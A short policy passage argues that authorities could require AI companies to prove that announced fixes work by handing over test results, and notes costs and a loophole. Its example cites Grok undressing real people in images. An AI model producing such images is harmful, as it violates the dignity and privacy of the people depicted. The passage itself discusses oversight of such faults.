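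Requiring proof that a fix worked intrudes less than dictating a chatbot's answers. If X announces that Grok no longer undresses real people in images, an authority can ask for the test results and check them without making new rules about what a chatbot may say. Testing would cost a large company little compared with a lawsuit, though a small one might need a cheaper version of the test. The main weakness of such a requirement is that a company could avoid it by announcing nothing, so it would have to apply to serious faults whether or not the company had promised to fix them.
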